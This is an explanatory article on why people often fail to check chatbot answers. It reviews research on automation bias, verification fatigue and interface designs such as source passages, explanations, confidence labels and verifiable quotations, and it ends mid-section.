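Surprise is much better at alerting people to errors when they know the subject. In the tax example, a layperson doesn't know what payment date to expect, so the wrong one doesn't surprise them. Someone who already believes the wrong date will find the answer reassuring. Yet in F-Secure's survey, 47.3% of users said they didn't question an answer further if it sounded right, while 21.8% said they didn't always have the time or energy to check.

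Citations can also discourage checking. Many of CNTI's interviewees took the presence of sources as proof of accuracy, and one felt no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), people in another set of interviews reasoned that they could trust an AI answer because it cited CNN, which they trusted. However, the pages chatbots cite often don't support the claims attributed to them.

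Other people want to check but can't. The most common obstacle in F-Secure's survey, named by 37.5%, was having no reliable source to check against, and telling people to be more careful won't help much with that.

### Automation bias

Psychologists were studying people's tendency to trust machines too much long before chatbots existed. They call it automation bias. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a classic definition that describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". That is, people use the machine's output as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves.

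Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed this in 1999 with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. The students had to watch a set of gauges and respond to certain events while doing other tasks. Half of them also had a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended responses. It was usually right, but the researchers made it miss some events and give wrong recommendations for others. The gauges were always correct, and the students knew this.

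Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to point out, while students without an aid missed about 3% of the same events. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that researchers use "error of omission" for missing a problem the aid didn't flag and "error of commission" for following its wrong advice.

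Chatbot users can make errors of commission, such as paying their tax in October because a chatbot said they could. They can also make errors of omission, such as never looking for a renewal clause in their lease because the AI summary didn't include one.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and attributed the problem to limited attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes their argument that people shift their attention away from whatever the machine seems to be handling. They found the effect in both experts and novices, particularly when people had several things to do at once. This fits ordinary chatbot use, since people who ask about a tax deadline usually want to finish their taxes, and checking the answer takes time away from that.

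Experiments with language models have found similar behavior. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles adapted from a test in which the obvious answer is often wrong. Some could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set up to answer some questions correctly and others wrongly. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in the experiment with 359 participants, people who consulted the assistant followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

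Participants caught about 20% of the AI's wrong answers and rejected about 7% of its right ones. Their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without AI when the AI was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Participants accepted about 80% of the wrong answers, but the drop in accuracy was much smaller because they didn't always consult the AI, and many would have got the puzzle wrong without it.

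The film-trivia experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues show that people can also stop noticing what they don't know. In one, 853 people answered questions, and some saw AI advice without having to ask. The advice reduced the share of "I don't know" answers by about 33 percentage points. Stakes of 10 cents a question made almost no difference to that reduction.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions for labeling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions marked as coming from AI when doing so took a little extra effort, or when they had a more favorable attitude towards AI.

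All this is good evidence that automation bias extends to chatbots, but the flight simulator isn't a perfect comparison. The students had reliable gauges in front of them and could check the aid at a glance. A chatbot user may have to search for several minutes to find anything as reliable, so users may accept a wrong answer because checking takes too long as well as because they trust the chatbot too much.

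### Three ways checking can wear people down

Verification fatigue is a decline in how often or how carefully people check as the checks accumulate. It can happen because their attention drifts, because they stop noticing warnings, or because they find mistakes so rarely that they stop expecting them. Psychologists have studied each of these causes, but mostly in settings that don't involve chatbots.

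In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like dial for two hours and report whenever its hand made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and over a quarter after that. Something similar could happen to a person who spends an afternoon checking a long AI report, but the experiment probably has little bearing on someone who looks up one deadline.

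People also get used to warnings. Anthony Vance and colleagues (2018) had people install phone apps over three weeks and showed them warnings about what data each app would access. People heeded the warnings less over time, but they continued to heed them much more often when each warning looked different from the last.

The notice that a chatbot can make mistakes may well be subject to the same effect. It looks identical whether the answer is right or wrong, so users who have seen it many times learn nothing new from seeing it again. But the notice might instead have been useless from the start. Researchers would have to follow new users from their first conversation to distinguish between these explanations.

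There is little evidence on chatbot users themselves. In the AOP's study, around a quarter of people who used Google's AI Mode about once a month finished their search inside it, compared with almost 40% of daily users. F-Secure found that 44.1% of weekly chatbot users accepted answers without further question if they sounded right, compared with 58.1% of people who used chatbots several times a day. Both studies compared different people at one point in time. People may check less as they get used to AI, or those who seldom check may find AI more convenient and so use it more.

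Biswas and Lin's logs come closer to a direct test of whether questioning answers wears people out, because they follow the same person through a conversation. In conversations with at least eight checkable exchanges, users were about three percentage points more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the one before. Fatigue should have made them less likely to, but this is only weak evidence against fatigue within a conversation, since a run of bad answers could also keep people suspicious. The result can't show whether people check less after months of use.

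### When mistakes become rare

The third kind of fatigue is the most relevant to the future of AI, because better systems make fewer mistakes. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images, similar to X-rays of luggage, for tools such as hammers. In the same task, people missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

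People are more likely to miss something they are looking for when it is rare, which is called the rare-target effect. If the effect applies to AI answers, users become more likely to miss each mistake as mistakes become rarer. But the total number missed can still fall, as it does in Wolfe and colleagues' results.

| Images with a tool | Share of tools missed | Tools per 1,000 images | Tools missed per 1,000 images |
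|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 500 | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 100 | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 10 | 3 |

If 9% of an AI system's answers are wrong and a user catches 74% of those mistakes, the user still accepts a wrong answer in about 2.3% of all cases. Once the system's error rate falls below 2.3%, the user will accept fewer wrong answers than before, even without checking anything. However, people may start to trust a more accurate system with bigger decisions, and then a smaller number of mistakes could do more harm.

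The effect also makes each check less worthwhile. If the catch rate halves because the user no longer expects to find anything, an error would have to cost about $69, rather than about $34, to justify a 46-second check at a 1% error rate.

Later research suggests that people can still see rare targets. Wolfe and others repeated the experiments in 2007 and found that people mainly became less willing to report a target, which also reduced false alarms. Some misses may have been hasty key presses, since Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their last response. A later study by Wolfe's group found that allowing corrections didn't always help.

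The evidence comes from students looking at images in laboratories and from professionals such as airport screeners, so it doesn't yet show how large the effect is for lay users reading AI answers. A false sentence can also be harder to spot than a hammer in an image. If even a user who expects mistakes would miss it without consulting another source, the more important question is whether the user opens that source.

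### Neglect or good judgment?

Checking less as mistakes become rarer can be reasonable. It follows from the rule for deciding whether to check, because a check that seldom finds anything prevents little harm. Most of the unclicked links in Pew's data may have been for questions where a mistake would not have harmed the user. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) points out that deferring to AI may be entirely rational in well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people.

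Some of the most alarming experiments are compatible with this view. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, and the assistant in Shaw and Nave's experiment was wrong about half the time. Participants weren't warned, and someone used to a chatbot that is right nine times out of ten has reason to expect the same in an experiment. These studies show what happens when trust is misplaced but don't measure how often it is misplaced in everyday use.

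But people may also skip checks that are worthwhile. In F-Secure's survey, 20.8% of respondents had shared AI answers before verifying them, and 25.2% had followed AI advice on a major decision, though the survey doesn't show how many of the latter had checked it first. F-Secure claims that people don't check more on sensitive subjects, but its published figures don't compare checking by subject. CNTI's interviews suggest that people do check more on such subjects, and 38.9% of respondents in Warren and colleagues' survey said that important or high-stakes subjects motivated them to double-check.

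The stronger evidence of neglect is that so many people rely on whether an answer sounds right. To decide well which answers to check, people need some idea of how likely each one is to be wrong, and how an answer sounds is a poor guide to that. People can also check Shaw and Nave's puzzles quickly. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. If the AI says that the ball costs 10 cents, the bat must cost $1.10, and a few seconds of addition show that the total would be $1.20, which is too high.

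To tell whether people skip checks out of neglect or good judgment, researchers would need to know what people asked, whether the answer was right, how much a mistake would have harmed them, and how long a check would have taken. They would also need to record checks made outside the chatbot and ask people how likely they thought a mistake was. None of the studies described here includes all of this information.

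Suppose users left 1,000 answers unchecked, and 20 were wrong, at a cost of $5 each. Spending 46 seconds checking each answer would have taken about $256 worth of time and, at a 74% catch rate, prevented $74 of harm, so the users were right not to check everything. If five of the 20 mistakes had instead cost $500 each, checking every answer would have prevented about $1,900 of harm. Even then, checking only the high-stakes answers would have been better.

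An experiment could also make checking quicker for a randomly chosen group of users. If people skip checks because they take too long, these users should check more, especially when the stakes are high. If they still didn't check answers that could cost them hundreds of dollars, neglect would be a much better explanation than lack of time.

### What keeps people checking

An intervention can reduce overreliance just by making people suspicious of every answer. To see whether it improves their judgment, researchers have to measure how many right answers people reject as well as how many wrong ones they catch. Suppose a warning leads someone to reject 80% of wrong answers instead of 74%, but also 25% of right answers instead of 9%. This person has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the gap between the two rejection rates has shrunk from 65 percentage points to 55.

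General warnings seem to have little effect. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review, found that warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it covered. In one study, medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice just as much when they saw a notice that it can make mistakes. In another, measures that drew attention to where information came from made people more skeptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of specific false claims.

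Specific warnings are more promising. The review describes research by Cabrera and colleagues in which people who learned where an AI system tended to fail became better at spotting its mistakes and deciding when to rely on it, in three kinds of task. A tax chatbot might warn that it often confuses filing deadlines with payment deadlines. This would give the user a reason to check one claim and leave the rest alone, but somebody has to discover the pattern first.

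Highlighting doubtful parts of an answer is less certain to help. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting reduced overreliance but made people more likely to reject correct answers. Jessica Bo and colleagues tested highlighting, a disclaimer, and advice that left people to work out the final answer themselves. These measures reduced overreliance but generally didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on the AI.

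Other designs make people think before they accept an answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested three in an experiment on choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some people had to wait for the AI's suggestion, some had to ask for it, and some had to make their own choice first. These designs, known as cognitive forcing functions, reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's suggestions did, but people least liked the designs that reduced it most.

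Forcing designs, such as a forced pause, don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients might become violent. A forced pause takes the same time for every answer, whether or not the answer needs checking. Waiting 30 seconds for each of 20 answers a day takes ten minutes, which is worth about $3.33 at $20 an hour.

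Guessing first seems more useful when the user knows something about the subject. A person who guesses that a train journey takes two hours will probably notice if the chatbot says five. Someone who has never filed a tax return can only guess at random whether an extension also applies to payment. The guess might still help them realize that they don't know, which Marcoccia and colleagues found people tend to forget when AI advice is available.

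Money and feedback together have produced one of the clearer improvements. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some of the 450 participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and found out immediately whether each answer was right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*, they rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% for participants without the bonus and feedback. Shaw and Nave also report that accurate AI amplified the gains from the incentives, which suggests that these participants became better at telling good advice from bad.

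Marcoccia and colleagues' results are harder to interpret because nearly all the advice in their experiment was wrong. When advice appeared automatically, it lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points without stakes and about 13 with them. People may have done better with stakes only because they trusted all advice less, and we can't tell from this experiment whether they would also have rejected more correct advice.

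Shaw and Nave's participants received the bonus and the feedback together, so we can't tell which helped more. Ordinary users often have plenty at stake already but rarely get immediate feedback.

Training has a mixed record. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions couldn't prevent automation bias. In a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, business consultants worked on a problem chosen because AI was likely to get it wrong. About 84% of those without AI solved it, compared with 70% of those with AI and 60% of those with AI and a short training in writing good prompts. Learning to get more out of the tool may have made the trained consultants trust it more.

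Practice with a machine that sometimes fails seems to work better. Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) found that people checked an automated aid's advice more thoroughly if they had seen it make mistakes during training, but this didn't reliably stop them from following wrong advice. In Wolfe's 2007 experiments, short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets after targets became rare again. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into luggage scans and tell screeners whether they spotted them.

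A chatbot company could do something similar with a practice mode that includes harmless mistakes and reveals them right afterwards. Users can also ask a chatbot ten questions about their own job or hometown, where they can recognize mistakes without looking anything up. Some of CNTI's interviewees already run their own tests on chatbots before deciding whether to use them. Ten questions are too few to measure an error rate, and a chatbot that answers accurately about a user's hometown may still be wrong about their taxes. But the user gets immediate feedback on every answer and sees how convincing a wrong one can sound.

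## Showing evidence beside the answer

Practice and warnings rely on users putting more effort into checking. Developers can also make checking easier by showing a source passage, a written explanation, a confidence score or highlights on doubtful words next to the answer. Some of these displays help people catch errors, while others mainly make the answer more convincing.

### The article, three passages or an explanation

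The 46 seconds and the 74% catch rate used earlier come from one of three groups in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. In it, 162 US adults each judged 15 AI answers to questions about three popular science articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the question and the answer, and the third read an explanation written by an AI model.

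| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |

Using the explanation took little more than half as long as using the article, and the differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. But people with the explanation accepted 86.5% of the answers, when only 70% were right. Even if they accepted every right answer, they must also have accepted more than half of the wrong ones.

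The averages also give the catch rate, d. People judge correctly when they accept a right answer or reject a wrong one, and acceptance counts both the right and the wrong answers they accept. Subtracting acceptance from accuracy therefore cancels out the right answers and leaves only the wrong ones, which make up 30% of the total:

accuracy − acceptance = 0.3 × d − 0.3 × (1 − d)

d = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6

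This is about 74% for the whole article (0.5 + (0.857 − 0.715) / 0.6), 81% for the passages and 41% for the explanation. The false alarm rate follows from the right answers that people didn't accept.

We calculate the time spent per error caught by dividing the seconds per judgment by the share of all answers that were both wrong and caught (0.3 × d).

| Derived from the averages | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
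|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Seconds per error caught | 207 | 136 | 209 |

Readers of the explanation spent almost half as much time per answer as readers of the article, but they caught only a little over half as many errors, so both groups spent the same time per error caught.

These figures are approximate. Irons and colleagues timed only correct judgments, so the figures leave out the time people spent on answers they misjudged. The 30% share of wrong answers is also an average. If the true share was 27%, the catch rates would be 76%, 84% and 39%, and the ranking would stay the same. In the researchers' own test, people with the explanation caught significantly fewer errors than the other two groups, but the difference between passages and article could be due to chance. They also excluded people who hadn't opened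 the evidence, so the results describe only users who look at it.

The passages worked less well for answers that combined information from several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to a species. People with the whole article were significantly more accurate on these answers than people with the explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with the passages, but this second difference wasn't statistically significant. For short answers, such as a location, the type of evidence didn't significantly affect accuracy.

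Three paragraphs may not contain everything needed to confirm a long list. People shown passages accepted fewer of these combined answers than people shown the article. Irons and colleagues suspect the people shown passages rejected answers they couldn't verify from them.

### What the explanation was told to do

The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or incorrect. The explanations actually came from the same small model that had written the answers, and the researchers had prompted it to justify each answer. Some explanations still gave reasons against a wrong answer, and the researchers kept those.

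The 41% catch rate therefore applies to people who treated a model as a checker when it was arguing for the answer. A stronger model instructed to look for mistakes would probably have helped more. But the experiment resembles ordinary use, since a chatbot that explains its own answer usually argues for it.

Participants who saw an explanation trusted it no more than others trusted the passages or the article. But they trusted the AI that produced the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.3 in the passage group and 4.1 in the article group.

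### Explanations that are convincing and wrong

An earlier experiment found much the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers judged claims that other people had written to fool readers. Some saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, while others saw an explanation that GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, had written from the same paragraphs. GPT-3.5's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table separates the claims it got right from the ones it got wrong.

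| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | – |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| AI arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | – |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who saw only the claim. Those who spotted a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation called a claim false and then gave facts that confirmed it.

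Showing people AI arguments for and against each claim made them less likely to follow the wrong side, but also less accurate on the claims that the single explanation got right. Their overall accuracy works out at about 69%, compared with 74% for the single explanation. The model could write a good argument for a false claim, such as the claim that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. The model wrote that Wikipedia ranked him third, although he was fifth.

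People took the most time when they had both the passages and the explanation, with no clear benefit over passages alone. When the explanation was wrong, accuracy was 43% with both and 54% with only the passages. With 16 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance, but a larger experiment found a similar pattern.

### Sources and visible contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with an AI answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

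| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. An explanation made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of this drop in accepted wrong answers, raising the share from 68% to 77%.

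The sources were mostly accurate and relevant, which users can't count on in practice because chatbot citations often fail to support the claim. Even these sources helped only a little. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on any. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't open them.

Participants spent about one minute longer on questions where they opened a source. If opening sources caused the whole improvement, catching one more wrong answer took about 16 extra minutes, even though half of the answers were wrong. More careful participants may have been more likely to open sources, so the true benefit could be smaller. When the answer was wrong, people who opened a source still followed it 63% of the time, perhaps because they had to find the relevant passage themselves.

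Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One accompanied a "yes" to the question of whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with such contradictions and 83% of those with consistent explanations.

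This comparison is weaker than the one for sources because the researchers hadn't planned which explanations would contain contradictions, and the three questions may have been easier. It still fits how people caught wrong explanations in Si and colleagues' experiment. Lay users can find a contradiction without knowing the subject, but they can't detect a wrong explanation this way if it is consistent.

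### "I'm not sure, but"

A chatbot can also express doubt in its wording. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this by asking 404 people eight medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong half the time. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal versions such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

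People whose AI expressed doubt in the first person answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% for people whose AI expressed no doubt. Impersonal wording had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. The AI was wrong half the time, and people without it did about as well as the first-person group, at 74%, and were faster.

The researchers attached the phrases to right and wrong answers equally often, so the wording didn't reveal which answers were wrong. Seeing the phrases seems to have made people more alert in general. When the AI was wrong, people in the first-person group answered correctly 52% of the time if its answer expressed doubt and 44% if it didn't, compared with 33% for people who never saw any doubt. When the AI was right, a first-person phrase lowered accuracy only from 92% to 89%.

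A chatbot that expressed doubt mainly when it was likely to be wrong should help more than this. If a chatbot expressed doubt in every answer, people might get used to the phrase and ignore it, as they do with other repeated warnings. The first-person wording also made people less willing to use the system again, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid it.

### Confidence scores

Some interfaces show uncertainty in a separate label, such as "low confidence" or "85%". Warren and colleagues tested such labels, along with icons showing the sources, in an experiment with 5,151 US adults. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the answers were wrong. The wrong drug answer gave a maximum of 7,400 milligrams a day instead of the correct 2,400.

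The labels had little effect. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 on average and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. They also barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, which averaged 3.78 and 3.63 respectively. People saw only a screenshot, so they couldn't open the sources, and the researchers measured their opinions but not whether they acted on an answer. The experiment therefore tested first impressions and doesn't show how people would use a label while checking an answer.

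The team's interviews with eight people suggest one reason labels may not work well. Some took "85%" to mean the chance the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the source. One person thought a confident AI had already done the checking: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". This last reading is the most dangerous because people who hold it treat an estimate as a reason not to check.

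The interviewees generally preferred percentages to words because percentages seemed more exact. But in the experiment, people trusted answers with percentages least. Interviewees also liked seeing an excerpt from the source next to the claim it supported, which saves them from having to find the passage themselves, as they would with only a link.

### Highlighting doubtful words

*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating doubt about parts of an answer, argues that a score for a whole answer doesn't show the user which claims to check. In the tax example, "70% confident" could refer to any of the seven claims. Highlighting could mark the words "and pay". The user can then check the doubtful claims instead of rechecking or discarding everything.

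It also describes the main danger, which is that someone who sees a few highlighted phrases may reasonably assume the system has checked the rest. Highlights based on disagreement between repeated answers also tend to miss errors that the model makes every time. If "and pay" is one of these errors, it stays unmarked, and the highlights elsewhere may draw the user's attention away from it.

Highlights commonly use the probability the model gave each word as it wrote. This measures how predictable the word was, not whether the claim is true. The model may split the probability between "big" and "large" in a true sentence, and give high probability to the words of a popular misconception.

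*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of showing uncertainty with a plain answer. The 192 participants had degrees but did not work in medicine, and each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, to difficult medical questions. One group saw uncertain words highlighted in red, with darker shades for greater uncertainty. Another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and supporting or opposing arguments, each with its own score.

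Highlighting made people agree with the AI more often (73% of cases, compared with 67% for plain answers), and the effect didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The diagram had no significant effect on agreement but made people check less. With the diagram, they opened links for an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% for plain answers, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information".

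None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%. This is weak evidence against highlighting doubtful claims, because the highlights came from word probabilities that are often misleadingly high for wrong answers. The three displays also differed in how they calculated and showed doubt, so the diagram may have discouraged checking because it looked thorough rather than because it scored each argument separately.

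Earlier results are mixed. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Do and others in which answers were easier to validate, and people trusted them more, when parts were highlighted according to how factual they were. Greater trust is an improvement only if people place it in correct answers, which an experiment could test by using highlights of known accuracy.

### Diagrams of the evidence

Some systems display evidence as a map that users can explore. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) presents one built for food scientists. The system's chatbot draws on a database of links between foods, chemicals and diseases, compiled from over 155,000 scientific papers. Users can follow a chain such as oat bran to linoleic acid to high cholesterol, open the source sentence for each link, correct a bad search and have the system rewrite the answer. They see a summary of the evidence before the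 answer so that they can form a view first.

The researchers first tried a plainer version with five graduate students. It listed the evidence in tables next to the chat. The students tended to settle on the chatbot's answer and to trust the tables too much. The tables also made some failures hard to notice. When someone asked why spinach is good for gout, the system looked up gout but not spinach, and the only sign of this was a missing row.

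Six people with food science experience then used the full system. They traced some discrepancies back to the evidence and used their own knowledge to recognize gaps in the database, including an apparent error in how it had recorded a paper. Lee and colleagues conclude that users can't verify information missing from both the evidence and their own knowledge. A layperson would reach this limit much sooner.

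The studies didn't measure how often users caught errors or compare the tool with reading the papers, so they can't show whether the tool is worth the extra effort. Lee and colleagues also cite research in which even specialists in such databases trusted wrong AI output too much when it came with a helpful-looking picture.

### Evidence or a verdict

Irons and colleagues connect their results to older research on automation. A machine that gathers information usually helps its user, but one that also recommends a decision can make the user less likely to notice its errors. This suggests that fetching evidence for an AI answer helps people, while giving a verdict on the answer makes them more likely to defer to it. Results from the experiments with passages, sources and explanations are mostly consistent with this, and in two of them people accepted more wrong answers when an explanation accompanied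 the evidence.

In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the drawn route explained the AI's answer, yet it reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes because anyone could see if it crossed a wall. The contradictory explanations in Kim and colleagues' later experiment probably helped for the same reason. So an explanation can work well if people who don't know the subject can see its mistakes, but they can't with most explanations of tax rules or medical advice.

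The first-person wording doesn't provide evidence either, but it fits the second half of the principle. It makes the verdict less firm, and people defer to the verdict less.

Fetching evidence also requires judgment about which passages to show. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the ten paragraphs contained everything needed to settle a claim 81.5% of the time, and people were much less accurate when any of it was missing. In the tax example, a search for text resembling "until October 15 to file and pay" might return the paragraph about filing and miss the one about payment. The user would then see a genuine passage from the tax agency that seems to confirm the error. The passages should therefore come with a link to the full page.

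The most serious objection is that deferring to a verdict makes sense when the verdict is usually right. Given the accuracy rates from Si and colleagues' experiment, readers of explanations would judge claims more accurately overall than readers of passages if the explanations were right more than about 70% of the time. If a newer model's explanations were right for 950 of 1,000 claims, and people judged them as they did in the experiment, readers of the explanations would misjudge about 156 claims and readers of the passages about 223.

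But readers given explanations would follow about 33 of the 50 wrong ones, while readers given passages would misjudge only about 23 of the same claims. Passages would be the better choice only if errors on these claims did at least eight times as much harm as errors on the rest. These figures are rough, since people might judge differently when mistakes are rarer.

Given the rates from Irons and colleagues' experiment, the best choice also depends on how much a wrong answer would cost the user. Suppose 9% of answers are wrong, the user's time is worth $20 an hour, and rejecting a right answer costs $5. Counting time, missed errors and false alarms, the explanation is cheapest when a wrong answer would cost less than about $15. The whole article is cheapest between about $15 and $37, and passages are cheapest above that. If rejecting a right answer costs nothing, passages are cheaper than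 the explanation once a wrong answer would cost more than about $1.20.

The user should therefore want to see the agency's own words for the tax payment, where a mistake costs at least $60, and preferably read them before any explanation. Si and colleagues suggest that a system could choose for the user, showing an explanation when it is probably right and passages when it is probably wrong. That would require reliable estimates of when the AI is wrong. Highlights and confidence scores would need the same estimates to be useful.

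## Producing answers in a form that is easy to check

Even when developers can't tell which answers are wrong, they can change the form of every answer so that part of the check takes seconds or can be automated. A program can confirm that a quotation occurs in its source, that a number comes from a particular table cell, or that each line of a proof follows from earlier ones. The user has to judge the rest, and the methods differ mainly in how much they leave to the user.

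### Quotations that software can match

The simplest method is to have the model copy a passage and let software search the source for it. But an exact search rejects some genuine quotations. *GRACE* (2026), which builds a set of questions about Canadian law, found that an AI model often joined the opening words of a provision to the relevant subparagraph and skipped the text between them. An exact search can't find the joined passage, even though all its words are in the act. The project's software therefore accepts a quotation if every piece of it appears word for word in the act, and discards the question if any piece is missing.

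A matching rule can also be too loose. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a system that judges how original a research paper is. The system sensibly withdraws a judgment that earlier work refutes a claim of originality if it can't find the supporting quotation. But it counts a quotation as found once a similarity score passes 0.6, so a quotation missing the word "not" would probably pass.

Developers can avoid the matching problem by having software, rather than the model, copy out the quotation. Anthropic's *Citations* documents a feature that does this for companies building products on Claude. The software first splits the user's documents into sentences. Claude then writes its answer and gives, for each claim, the position of the sentences that support it. The software copies those sentences from the document, so the quotations always match it, although Claude can still point to the wrong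 sentence. The programmer Simon Willison credits Matt Yeung with an earlier version of the idea, called "deterministic quoting".

Anthropic guarantees that the pointers lead to real places in the documents, but not that every value Claude extracts has a pointer. The feature also can't cite images or scanned pages without readable text, which might include a lease that a tenant uploads.

Quotation marks in an ordinary chatbot answer carry no such guarantee. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) asked models to extract parents' concerns from ten interviews in the parents' own words, but didn't require exact copies. Only 47% of GPT-5.4's quotations were word for word, or 59% ignoring punctuation. When *Verifiable by Construction* required exact copies, the same model attached an exact quotation to 98% of its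 claims. The tasks differed and ten interviews is a small sample, but the instruction to copy exactly probably explains much of the gap.

Quotations save time for people checking an answer. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, had 31 crowdworkers check cited sentences from seven systems, which ranged from lists of excerpts to freely written answers. People checked direct quotations fastest. Rewording the quotations added more than 40% to the time, and some freely written answers took three times as long. Readers only have to make sure that a quotation isn't out of context, but with a paraphrase they also have to compare its meaning with the original.

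### A real quotation can support half a sentence

*Verifiable by Construction* gave 14 models 222 questions to answer from four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to nearly every claim, but the quotations fully supported only 37% of its claims. The best models reached 72% to 78%. An AI judge rated the support and agreed closely with two of the researchers on a sample of 70.

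When a quotation didn't fully support a claim, the model had usually added a detail to the claim. Quotations unrelated to the claim were rare. Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking 81 milligrams of aspirin a day "from 12 weeks' gestation" to lower the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The quotation included the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not week 12. In other cases, models turned a "should" into a "must", or applied advice for one group of patients to everyone.

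In the tax example, software would approve the quotation about filing by October 15 because the sentence really comes from the tax agency, even if it appears next to the claim that people have until then "to file and pay". A user who compares the two word by word can see within seconds, without knowing any tax law, that the agency's sentence doesn't mention paying.

Developers can close much of this gap before the user sees the answer. The researchers had an AI model look for the missing evidence in the guideline sections that Opus 5 had already read. It found missing evidence for 316 of 658 claims, which raised the share with full support from 37% to 85%. Most models also did better when told that their quotations must cover every point. The conditions were favorable, since an AI model had written each question from a section of the guidelines and the evidence should therefore have been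 there.

Text matching can also replace AI checkers on a task they do badly. In the hardest cases in *Is this Citation on Point?*, the citation gave the wrong page of the right court case. Most of the passages quoted the case directly, so a simple search for the quoted words would have shown whether they were on the cited page.

### Numbers that point to a table

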